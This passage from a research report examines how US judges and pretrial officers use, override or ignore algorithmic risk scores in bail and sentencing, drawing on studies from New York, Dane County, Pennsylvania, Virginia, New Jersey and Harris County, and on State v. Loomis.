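In the last row, which considers risk only for people with serious charges, the gap between Black and white defendants disappears. Picard and colleagues recommend this approach, but the figures look doubtful. According to the row above, only 15 percent of white defendants had a violent felony or domestic violence charge. For the combined rule to detain 13 percent of white defendants, nearly nine in ten of those facing such charges would have to be in the top two risk categories, compared with 18 percent of white defendants overall. That seems unlikely,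 because the formula adds points for some property, drug and weapons charges but none for assault or domestic violence. The other rows still show that the choice of rule matters, since changing only the cut-off narrows the gap between Black and white defendants from 19 points to 12.

### The tool New York judges received

New York City has its own risk assessment tool, so researchers can compare the simulations with what happened in court. The Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, interviews people before their first hearing and gives the results to the judge and both lawyers. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of the researchers behind the 2018 simulation, disclose that the agency also supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab in building an algorithm for the city. The version that the agency and the mayor's office introduced in late 2019 predicts whether someone will attend every court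 date.

In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025), Goh, Rempel and Weill examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended non-financial release without conditions for 87 percent of Black defendants, 88 percent of Hispanic defendants and 85 percent of white defendants. They suggest that its recommendations may vary less across these groups than other tools' recommendations do because it predicts court attendance instead of new arrests.

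The judges' decisions were much less even. The table shows violent felony cases, nearly all of which are eligible for bail under New York law.

| Violent felony cases | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release without conditions | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judge granted it when the tool recommended it | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail when the tool recommended release | 44% | 39% | 29% |

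If judges had always followed the tool's release recommendations, Black and white defendants would have been released without conditions at almost the same rate. In practice, the rates differed by 17 percentage points among defendants who received the same recommendation. About half of that gap remained after Goh and colleagues adjusted for differences such as criminal record and housing. The rest arose largely because judges gave extra weight to facts that the score already included, much as Green and Chen's online participants had done.

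This is the clearest case of judges adding a disparity that the tool's recommendations did not have. It is less clear that they did so by overriding the tool, because the study can't show whether they looked at it. They may have made the same decisions without it. New York's bail statute also lists factors that the tool leaves out, including any history of using or possessing a gun, and judges followed only 11 percent of release recommendations in violent felony cases involving firearms.

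Judges may also have been wrong about violent charges. People in New York charged with violent felonies are more likely than other defendants to return to court. Yet the city's table requires a higher score before it recommends releasing them, on the assumption that judges would want one. When the tool recommended releasing these defendants and judges did so, 92 percent came to every hearing. The many people judges did not release might have missed court more often, but they would have had to miss it far more often to justify bail on that ground.

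### Why the tool did worse than judges in Dane County

These results seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the tool on its own would have set needless cash bail more often than judges did. Much of the conflict comes from a difference in what the researchers compared. In Dane County they tested the tool's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail more often than judges set it. In the unnamed city they adjusted the tool's cut-off until it released as many people as each judge did.

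The same tool can do worse in the first comparison and better in the second. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released without bail.

| | Given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released and arrested | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 25 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Tool, using the county's cut-off | 36 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Tool, with the cut-off moved to match judges | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

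Following the tool at the county's cut-off leads to needless bail for 6 more people than the judges' own decisions do, and to slightly more errors in total. Moving the cut-off brings both kinds of error below the judges' numbers. The tool ranks people better than the judges do in both cases, since moving the cut-off doesn't change the ranking.

The two studies also deal differently with outcomes nobody can see. When the Dane County researchers compared judges with the tool alone, they let the hidden outcomes take any value the data allowed, which left many comparisons inconclusive. Angelova and colleagues made a stronger assumption, that they could extend the pattern across judges to people whom judges had jailed. Without that assumption, allowing every possible outcome for those people, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Under a compromise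 that extended the pattern only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and allowed any outcome for the remaining people, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. The finding is therefore fairly robust, but its precision comes from comparing dozens of judges, which the Dane County researchers could not do.

Dane County used the PSA, a national formula, while the unnamed city had built its tool from its own cases and updated it several times. If a defendant paid cash bail and went home, the Dane County researchers counted the decision as harsh, while the researchers in the unnamed city counted it as a release.

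Judges in the unnamed city also had less information than Dane County's commissioners, who had a police account and the lawyers' arguments. Most of the city's judges had decided before anyone spoke. Their overrides may have been poor partly because they knew little beyond what the tool had already counted. If so, longer hearings with a defence lawyer might improve judges' decisions as much as stricter rules about following the score, but neither study tested this.

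## Why judges follow, ignore or reinterpret scores

Court records show how often judges depart from a recommendation but not why. Several researchers have gone into courts to ask judges and staff, who cited fear of blame, disagreement with a tool's aims, doubts about its data, lack of time and local custom. Some judges had never noticed the score. These answers need checking against records where possible, because people don't always know what influences them, as Green and Chen's experiments showed.

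In *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) used records from a large county in the south-eastern United States to study how it treated defendants after adopting a risk assessment tool. They found little evidence that people spent less time in jail or that judges granted more non-financial release. This was largely because judges often replaced the tool's recommendation with something harsher, frequently a financial condition, particularly for Black and Latino defendants. These departures were also associated with more failures on release, but they didn't necessarily cause them, since judges may have been harsher with people who really were riskier.

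### Fear of blame

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

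Many of the judges were afraid of releasing someone who then hurt another person. Judges in the Southern court, who stand for re-election, had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that could put them in the paper tomorrow. A score gave them a way to defend a decision. One judge admitted that when a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he sometimes cited the statute and the score to justify a different decision. At most of the hearings Esthappan watched, judges began by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When they went against the score, they said they were doing so "despite" it and added a brief remark about the case.

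This fits Albright's suggestion that Kentucky's release recommendation shifted some of the blame from judges to the legislature. But a judge who jails a low-scoring defendant faces no political consequences, so fear of blame should make judges depart from scores mostly in the harsher direction, as they did in the county Copp and colleagues studied.

Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to justify punishment. The interviews only partly support this, because the judge with the unhappy victim used the score to justify leniency. Esthappan did not measure how the scores affected release. When judges in Dane County disagreed with the tool, they were usually more lenient than it was, so fear of blame can't explain overrides everywhere. The main evidence for that fear is judges' own accounts. The closest measurement comes from the unnamed city, where weaker judges released fewer people after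 seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. They may have feared blame, or they may have come to think that defendants were more dangerous.

### The charge and the purpose of bail

Judges also told Esthappan that they set scores aside when the charge seemed much more or less serious than the score implied. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues heard similar reasons from judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early, one each on the East Coast, in the Midwest and on the West Coast. Their 2021 article, *The Intuitive-Override Model*, does not give the number of judges or the dates of the visits.

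Pretrial officers, as well as judges, override risk assessment tools. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, 26 across 11 states and 48 in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most interviewees worked for pretrial agencies, which calculate the scores and report them to the court. Virginia's pretrial tool is separate from its sentencing tools, and pretrial officers there can depart from the pretrial tool's recommendation. The table gives cases from the three studies.

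| Case | Tool's result | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge involving a gun with a large magazine (Esthappan) | Low risk | Judge ordered detention | The weapon |
| 62-year-old with 0.1 gram of crack cocaine (Esthappan) | High risk, strictest conditions if released | Judge rejected the recommendation | The score came from a long criminal record |
| People repeatedly charged with public nuisance (DeMichele and colleagues) | Very high risk, no release | Judge was inclined to override | Detention seemed counterproductive |
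| Homeless person who uses heroin daily (Riley) | Release | Pretrial officer favoured jail | Fear of an overdose |
| Arson charge, no criminal record (Riley) | Release | Pretrial officer added a supervised release plan | Too little was known about the person |
| Rape charge (Riley) | Release | Pretrial officer recommended no bond | Fear of blame |

Some of these people disagree with the tool's prediction, and others with how to act on it. The judge in the nuisance cases could accept that the defendants would probably miss court and still think jail was a bad response. The officer worried about heroin wanted to prevent something the tool doesn't predict, so a more accurate forecast of court attendance would not change her mind. A court that counts these two decisions as errors of prediction will misunderstand them.

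The gun case is harder to classify because the judge may have thought the weapon made the defendant more dangerous than his score suggested, or thought the offence too serious for release whatever the risk. Esthappan argues that many judges used their own moral views of a charge to decide when a score was credible. A serious charge doesn't always mean a high risk, as New York's figures on court attendance show. One judge DeMichele and colleagues interviewed found it hard to accept releasing someone charged with burglary, even though the data suggested he would not commit another burglary.

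New York's records also confirm that charges affect judges' decisions, especially when a gun is involved. But the records can't show whether judges expected those defendants to miss court or wanted to detain them for other reasons.

### Doubts about the data

In 2015 Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, began studying four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. She interviewed judges, defence lawyers, probation officers and others, and compared the courts with five newsrooms in Paris and New York that had software for tracking readers. *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that managers in both settings described their organisations as modern and data-driven, while many of the staff made little use of the software. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores. Some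 doubted the scores' reliability because private companies had built the tools, and one former prosecutor preferred to look at "actual behaviors". A court's announcement that it has adopted a tool is therefore weak evidence that its judges use it.

One judge Esthappan interviewed worried that her county's tool gave too much weight to unemployment and unfinished schooling, which are more common in some groups but don't make their members dangerous. She also pointed out that some of the information came from defendants and might be wrong. Judges in the Southern court, who mostly did not know the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, were more sceptical than judges elsewhere.

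The PSA avoids the first of these problems by leaving out work and education, but some of the judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed distrusted it for that reason. Their courts had previously used other tools, and they had come to associate the missing factors with risk. No choice of inputs could satisfy every judge, because one wanted a tool to consider housing, drug use and community ties, while another thought it was fairer to stop asking about jobs and community ties in a city with many homeless people.

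Judges may also voice doubts about the data as a respectable way to express a different objection. Esthappan cites earlier research by Christin and the sociologist Sarah Brayne in a Southern court where judges saw the scores as a way to monitor them and devalue their expertise, and effectively ignored the scores. A judge who feels that way might tell an interviewer that the inputs are unreliable, and might sincerely hold both objections.

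### A quick answer or a second opinion

Lack of time can make a judge follow a score he would otherwise question. One judge told Esthappan that when he saw a high score, he looked for the facts behind it to decide whether he agreed. But if he had just run into court without reading the file, he went straight to the score. Another judge doubted her county's tool but still found its scores useful when they were very high or very low. These are judges' descriptions of their own habits, which a court could test by comparing how often judges follow the tool on busy and quiet days.

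DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a score could be better used to prompt judges to stop and think when it conflicts with their first impression. They borrow the intuitive-override model, in which a judge quickly decides by intuition and then checks the decision with slower reasoning. The model comes from Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who found in experiments that judges rely on intuition as much as other people do. DeMichele and colleagues used the model to interpret their interviews and did not test it.

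The interviews suggest that many judges don't use the score this way. The judges who most liked the PSA tended to say that it confirmed decisions they had already reached and would be most useful to younger colleagues. The score can't correct a judge who takes agreement as proof that she was right and disagreement as proof that the tool missed something. The Dane County trial gives some support to this interpretation, since the PSA printout changed few decisions.

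Surveys can make scores look more influential than they are. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and others in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. But Dane County's judges matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of the cases where they had not seen it. Much of the agreement judges report may therefore come from reaching the same conclusion independently.

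Many judges also misunderstood how a score could affect racial disparities. Most of those DeMichele and colleagues interviewed expected the PSA to reduce disparities or leave them unchanged, because it does not include race. One said he had never thought about the matter. A judge who expects the PSA not to widen disparities has little reason to check whether his own overrides differ by race.

### Pennsylvania's unused sentencing tool

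Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used a sentencing tool that the legislature ordered in 2010 and that reached the courts in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in Allegheny, Philadelphia, Delaware, Dauphin and York counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the tool's result, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five of the judges called it useless or worthless.

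The tool scores people from 0 to 18 on their risk of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. Judges never see the score. Instead, a box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the score is low or high, and "NA" if it is in the middle. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge consider ordering a report on the defendant's background. The state hoped these reports would help judges find people suitable for alternatives to prison.

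The commission had planned to show judges a defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them strongly negative. Civil liberties groups and community organisations warned of racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts, including the scores. Judges then saw the same label for the least and most risky defendants, and could not tell from it which kind a defendant was. One judge suspected that colleagues would take the label as a sign of danger because they knew it came from a risk tool.

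The redesigned tool could work only by changing how often judges ordered reports, but judges had settled habits. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. The contents varied by county, and in Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks just because a computer program had recommended a report.

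Many judges did not know where to find the recommendation on the form, and several asked Pruss to show them. One did not believe the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted the six months of training that the commission planned. Another judge was attending an online training session while talking to Pruss. Some judges who declined to take part said they knew too little about the tool, so awareness among all judges may have been even lower.

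The commission's own analysis found that judges ordered reports at the same rate after the tool was introduced as before. The evidence for why comes mostly from interviews. Pruss argues that county customs, the tool's weakened design and poor communication explain the lack of effect better than distrust of algorithms does. Her best evidence is that only one of the four judges who strongly supported other risk assessment tools regularly consulted this one. Several judges wanted more data at sentencing, including evidence about which sentences reduce reoffending.

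The interviews also suggest that judges resist any outside control. Nine judges said that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, though none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven thought their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

Pruss, who has taken part in campaigns against such technology, also concludes that states should abandon risk assessment because it uses scarce resources without showing benefits. Pennsylvania's experience is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, because the state had removed from its tool almost everything a judge might have found useful. It is better evidence of how a compromise can fail to give judges a reason to use a tool. Opponents made Pennsylvania's tool less likely to do harm, and the commission met its legal duty to produce one.

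Judges outside Pennsylvania also use risk assessment inconsistently. In *Judging Risk* (2020), Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found that judges' use of it varied widely and that they were divided about its value at sentencing.

### Scores that change or disappear before the hearing

Virginia's pretrial tool requires an interview in jail, so a defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score. Some refuse because nobody has explained what the interview is for. Pretrial officers in one area suspected that jail staff falsely reported refusals to avoid arranging interviews. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note of non-cooperation against the defendant, although refusing to talk to a pretrial officer has nothing to do with whether the defendant will appear in court.

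When the interview does take place, the officer has to turn the answers into points. One officer counted people as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, as the state's training taught, and accepted informal work. A colleague in the same office required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Another officer said that in cases close to the line between release and detention, the officer sometimes changed the defendant's answers about work or drugs to see whether the recommendation changed. If the new answer seemed legitimate, the officer kept it, and the judge would see the recommendation but not the change.

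Virginia also lets officers openly override the tool's recommendation in up to 15 percent of cases, with a written explanation. Officers can get around this limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding comments that contradict it. Some used overrides to protect themselves. The officer in the rape example preferred to recommend no bond and "let the judge override me", so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later crime. But a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation is easier to blame. If the judge also wants to avoid blame, the defendant can stay in jail even though the tool recommended release.

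Riley's evidence comes from interviews and visits, so it can't show how often any of this happens. But it does reveal a problem with override statistics. If an officer changes an answer and the judge follows the resulting recommendation, the records show a judge complying with the tool. Kentucky limits this kind of discretion by calculating PSA scores centrally and without an interview. Its pretrial officers write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, though, and these can still persuade a judge to depart from the score.

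### The case for discretion

Judges defend overrides by pointing out that they have information the tool does not use. DeMichele and colleagues note that people who miss court because they lack transport, have a drug addiction or are fleeing need different responses, but the PSA counts their missed hearings the same way. In domestic violence cases, judges wanted to read the police report and know whether the victim was afraid. One judge said the job was to "connect those dots" that a pretrial report misses.

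The law also requires judges to consider the individual. All the judges Esthappan interviewed said they had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions that would bring the defendant back to court. A score can't choose those conditions for them. If 20 of every 100 people with a certain score miss court, the score doesn't identify those 20 or show which of them would come if sent a reminder. About half the judges Pruss interviewed objected that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity. A formerly imprisoned person who helped design her interviews shared this concern, so it doesn't come only from judges protecting their authority.

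Officials can sometimes use their discretion to correct a tool. Pruss cites a study in which Pennsylvania child welfare workers used an algorithm to help screen reports of neglect. The workers considered each family's situation more broadly and allowed for the algorithm's limitations, and so reduced the racial gap that its recommendations would have produced. Virginia judges likewise softened the effect of the state's sentencing tool on young defendants.

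The argument that judges know more than the tool still depends on their using that knowledge well. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that judges alone are right about 50 percent of the time, the tool about 60 percent, and the two together about 80 percent. No data supported these figures. In the unnamed city, most judges did worse than the tool. This evidence weakens the legal argument less, because a defendant can be entitled to an individual decision even if it is no more accurate than the tool. But judges need facts about the defendant to make such a decision. In three of the four courts Esthappan studied, judges complained that a shortage of public defenders left many defendants without a lawyer and judges without the facts they needed.

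## Courts and legislatures: the rules set around the tools

The law lets judges override a risk score. Courts and legislatures also decide whether a judge must see the score, whether cash bail is available, and whether a prosecutor must ask for detention before a judge can order it. When New Jersey changed all of these rules at once, long jail stays fell by about a third. In Dane County, where judges got a score but the rules stayed the same, researchers detected no change in days spent in jail.

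### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone is incarcerated or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited the scores in arguing for a particular sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

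In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments that the risk scores had violated his right to due process. He said he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, but the court said he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and dispute the resulting scores. He said the scores described groups of people instead of him, but the court said a judge could consider them alongside other facts. He also objected to the use of gender, which the court thought made the predictions more accurate.

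The court then set limits. A judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision, and the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must list these limits, along with five warnings:

- The developer keeps the formula secret.
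- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- The developer built it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge may use a low score to help divert someone from prison but may not use a score to decide whether to incarcerate someone, and these are the same decision for a defendant on the border between prison and probation. The majority in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* used both "consider" and "rely", so Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would have trouble telling from a transcript which of the two a judge had done.

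The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the justices concluded that he had given them little or no weight. If the judge was mistaken, Loomis had no way to prove it. In Green and Chen's experiments, people who saw a score changed how they made decisions without seeming to notice, so a judge's sincere account is weak evidence of whether the scores affected a sentence.

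### Can judges correct the tool?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that, like Loomis, rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. He cites research suggesting that people can't do this, and concludes that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. The Loomis ruling gave equivant, which sells COMPAS, some help in making its tool look acceptable. The headline of the company's announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is about the court affirming the tool's use, although the text also quotes the condition that judges observe the limits.

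Green calls the reasoning in Loomis circular. The justices welcomed risk assessment partly because judges had made so many decisions by intuition, but they relied on the judge's discretion to correct the assessment. They didn't explain in their warnings how to make that correction. For example, they warned that studies have raised questions about race, but didn't specify whether a judge should treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as an 8, a 7 or a 5.

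The justices also cited a state manual that expected corrections staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and said they expected judges to use discretion too. Judges elsewhere have overridden pretrial tools far more often than that. In the unnamed city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool at deciding whom to release. The Loomis warnings address only the risk that people will defer to a bad score, but oversight can also fail when they reject a good one.

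Some people do correct algorithms, which is the best reply to Green. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child welfare tool show staff some wrong scores, and the staff overrode many of them. Virginia's judges also reduced their sentencing tool's effect on young defendants.

This reply shows that oversight can work, but not that requiring it is enough. The Allegheny staff had information about each family besides the score. Many bail judges have little other information and only a few minutes per case. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green made a similar point about the people who review Gmail accounts for Google, who have many cases and a tight schedule.

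Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it. A pilot that measured overrides could supply some of that evidence. The benefit of public review is less certain, since in Pennsylvania it led to a sentencing tool that judges hardly used.

Legislators still mostly choose human review, the simpler safeguard. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as fast becoming the default in American rules for government AI, both in the White House's national framework and in state bills.

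### New Jersey changes the whole system

New Jersey changed its bail law as well as giving judges a risk score. A study of the state's jails on one day in October 2012 had found that nearly 40 percent of the people in them were there because they could not pay bail, including 12 percent held on $2,500 or less. Courts also had no general power to detain a dangerous defendant who could pay. Rabner (2020), the state's chief justice, explained in a lecture that giving courts that power required both an amendment to the state constitution and a new statute.

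The reform took effect on 1 January 2017. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) divides it into five parts: the near-elimination of cash bail, the PSA with a local table of recommendations, detention without bail, supervision by pretrial staff, and deadlines for hearings and trials. The researchers work for MDRC, a research organisation. Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, funded their study.

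After an arrest, a police officer can issue a summons, which lets the person go home with a court date, or ask a judicial officer for a warrant, which means jail until a hearing. The PSA can inform this choice. Anyone jailed on a warrant must have a first hearing within 48 hours, with a public defender available. In 2017 the average wait was 1.2 days, down from 5.7 days before the reform. At the hearing the judge receives the PSA scores and a recommendation, but can't detain the defendant unless the prosecutor files a motion for detention. A separate detention hearing follows, usually about a week later.

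Anderson and colleagues used monthly figures from January 2009 to June 2016 to predict what would have happened in 2017 without the reform. The table compares their predictions with the actual figures for July 2017.

| | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 17,444 | 15,264 | −12.5% |
| People booked into jail | 3,445 | 3,573 | +3.7% (not significant) |
| Held 3 days or more | 2,743 | 2,303 | −16.0% |
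| Held 10 days or more | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36.2% |
| Held 30 days or more | 1,106 | 744 | −32.8% |

About as many people went to jail as before, but they left sooner. The number did not fall because people arrested on a warrant could no longer pay to avoid jail.

MDRC's *Study Finds New Jersey's Pretrial Reform Shows Early Signs* reports that the pretrial jail population fell by 43.9 percent between January 2015 and January 2018. This figure is more widely quoted but less useful for judging the reform, because two of those three years came before the reform took effect. Courts and police were preparing for it during 2016, which could explain some of the early fall, but probably not all of it.

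### Rearrests, missed hearings and race in New Jersey

The New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* compared people charged in 2014 with people charged in 2017. The share of released defendants charged with a new serious offence rose from 12.7 to 13.7 percent, and the average rate of court appearance fell from 92.7 to 89.4 percent. The judiciary's 2019 press release, *Judiciary Releases Annual Criminal Justice Reform Report*, called both rates stable.

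That is reasonable for new charges. Police fingerprinted far fewer people before the reform, so the courts could not track defendants as well and may have missed some later arrests. The change in court appearance is harder to dismiss. Missed appearances rose from 7.3 to 10.6 percent, an increase of almost half, although poor records from 2014 may have affected that comparison too. The rise is a drawback, though a small one compared with what the bail industry had predicted.

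In 2023 a state committee reported that defendants came to court more reliably than before the reform, and cited an appearance rate of 97.1 percent for 2020 (New Jersey Judiciary). Many people could attend by telephone or video that year, the first of the pandemic. Rates have since fallen but remain above 90 percent.

The share of released defendants charged with a new serious offence jumped after 2019, to about 20 percent for people arrested from 2020 to 2022, then fell to 17.6 percent for 2023, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. The bail rules are an unlikely cause of the jump, because they were largely the same in 2019 and 2020. Courts had suspended jury trials, so cases took longer and defendants had more time to be arrested again. Courts finished 78 percent of the cases begun in 2017 within the 22-month study period, compared with 47 percent of those begun in 2023. New laws also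 led the courts to erase many minor cases from their records, which removed lower-risk people from the calculation.

The reform did little to change the racial make-up of the jails. On one day in October 2018, there were about 6,000 fewer people in jail than on the same day in 2012, including about 3,000 fewer Black people, 1,500 fewer white people and 1,300 fewer Hispanic people. But according to Filter's *Working as Intended*, Black people still made up 54 percent of the jail population. Their share stayed much the same because they made up about half of the original jail population and about half of the reduction.

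The results for time in jail look better. The average wait before release fell by 5.7 days for Black defendants and 2.4 days for white defendants, so the gap between them shrank by more than three days. *Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness*, a later MDRC study by Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues, also found that both groups got out faster, but it found no meaningful reduction in the disparities that had been largest before the reform, which were in arrests and initial jail bookings. Bail judges have no control over arrests and, in New Jersey, not much over initial bookings.

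### How much did the tool contribute?

The PSA ranks New Jersey defendants well, according to the courts' own figures. Among people charged in 2023 and released, 10.9 percent of those with the lowest score for new arrests were charged with another offence, compared with 66.2 percent of those with the highest. These figures support the claim that the tool's scores predict new charges, but they don't show how many people would have been in jail if judges had never seen the scores.

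Anderson and colleagues measured the combined effect of the package's five parts, which started together across the state, so no group of counties had ended cash bail without adopting the PSA. Policing was also changing, and arrests for minor offences were 26.5 percent below the prediction in July 2017. Newark police were cutting back on stop-and-frisk, though the fall in arrests looked similar when the researchers left out Newark's county. Jeff Clayton, the head of a bail industry group, accepted the courts' figures but attributed much of the fall in the jail population to law enforcement rather than bail reform, according to Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?*.

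Officials also changed how police used the scores. At the start of 2017, the attorney general's guidelines let officers seek a warrant if either PSA score was 4 or higher. In May he lowered the threshold to 3 and included anyone with the violence flag. This meant a person with two scores of 3 could now face jail, even though the prediction had not changed.

The courts' figures for 2018 show how much the law limited judges' choices, whatever the scores were.

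| Defendants charged in 2018 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 135,009 | 100% |
| Jailed on a warrant until a first hearing | 44,383 | 33% |
| Prosecutor asked for detention | 21,749 | 16% |
| Judge ruled on the request | 16,930 | 13% |
| Judge ordered detention | 8,669 | 6% |

For about seven in eight defendants, no judge had to rule on detention because a police officer had issued a summons, a prosecutor had not asked for detention or had dropped the request, or the court had dismissed it. Under the old system, a judge could have kept many of these people in jail by setting a bail they couldn't pay. The PSA may still have influenced the officers and prosecutors, who could see it, but these totals don't measure how often it changed their decisions.

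The Dane County trial suggests that the other parts of the reform produced much of its effect. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the county already released most defendants without bail and so had less room to improve. A state could test this better by ending cash bail everywhere but giving judges the scores in only half of cases, chosen at random.

A new bail law does not guarantee a smaller jail population either. In 2017 Connecticut ended cash bail for most misdemeanours, with exceptions for domestic violence and for defendants whom a judge considers a serious risk. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports research by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and campaign group focused on incarceration. Connecticut held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month of 2016 and 3,500 in June 2026. Judges could still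 set cash bail for felonies, and the median bail was $50,000, compared with $5,000 in the other places Vera studied. New Jersey removed the option of cash bail for felonies, which may be why its jail population fell so much further.

### Harris County, Texas

A federal court found that judges in Harris County did not follow the pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. Yet the county's hearing officers seldom departed from the schedule of bail amounts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overrides come from close attention to the individual.

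The finding came from a class action that poor defendants brought in 2016. The federal court concluded that the misdemeanour bail system made poverty worse without meaningfully improving public safety or court attendance. An appeals court agreed that the county's procedures violated due process because they made decisions arbitrary in practice. The 2019 settlement, known as the ODonnell consent decree, lets most people charged with misdemeanours leave jail before trial without paying. As with Kentucky's automatic release programme, their release does not depend on a judge trusting a prediction.

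Brandon Garrett, who co-wrote *Judging Risk*, became the settlement's court-appointed monitor. He and his team have reported that many more misdemeanour defendants are released without cash bail and that rearrest rates have stayed broadly stable. These findings rest mainly on comparisons over time, so they can't rule out other influences on crime in Houston, but they count against the prediction that release without payment would cause a surge in rearrests.

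The settlement has lasted longer than the legal theory behind it. In 2023 the same appeals court threw out a similar case against Dallas County, ruling that federal courts should mostly stay out of pending state prosecutions, and overturned parts of its earlier Harris County decision. Texas passed laws in 2021 and 2025 that restrict release without cash bail. In August 2025 Attorney General Ken Paxton asked the federal court to end the settlement, and four of the county's misdemeanour judges later joined him.

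On 5 October 2026, Judge Lee Rosenthal refused the requests because they came years after the appeals court's ruling and so were not made within a reasonable time (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). Her decision was about timing, not whether the policy works. Four judges who want to be free of the rule must therefore keep following it, whereas a judge who dislikes a risk score can ignore it.

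### Policy in 2026

Reformers no longer agree that risk assessment should replace cash bail. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted Kentucky's validation study, withdrew its support for the tools in 2020 over their effects on racial justice. Later that year, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023. Its judges may consult a validated tool but may not deny release based on the tool alone. Four states, including Kentucky and New Jersey, still use the PSA statewide.

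The R Street Institute still recommends that states require a validated tool at the earliest bail decision, instead of bail schedules based on the offence. It also recommends that states check the tool's accuracy periodically and forbid judges to detain anyone on the score alone. These precautions are sensible but mostly concern the tool, so a county could follow all of them and still not know how often its judges override the score, or for which defendants.

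The strongest political pressure now concerns cash bail, not algorithms. In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that seeks to end cashless bail, partly by threatening the federal funding of places that have adopted it. MDRC's *Promising Strategies for Reforming Pretrial Justice Systems* had already warned that reforms of this kind are vulnerable to a sudden change in public opinion, even though it found no substantial harm to court attendance or public safety. If a state restored cash bail and kept its risk assessment tool, the tool would be just as accurate, but more people would probably be jailed because they couldn't pay.

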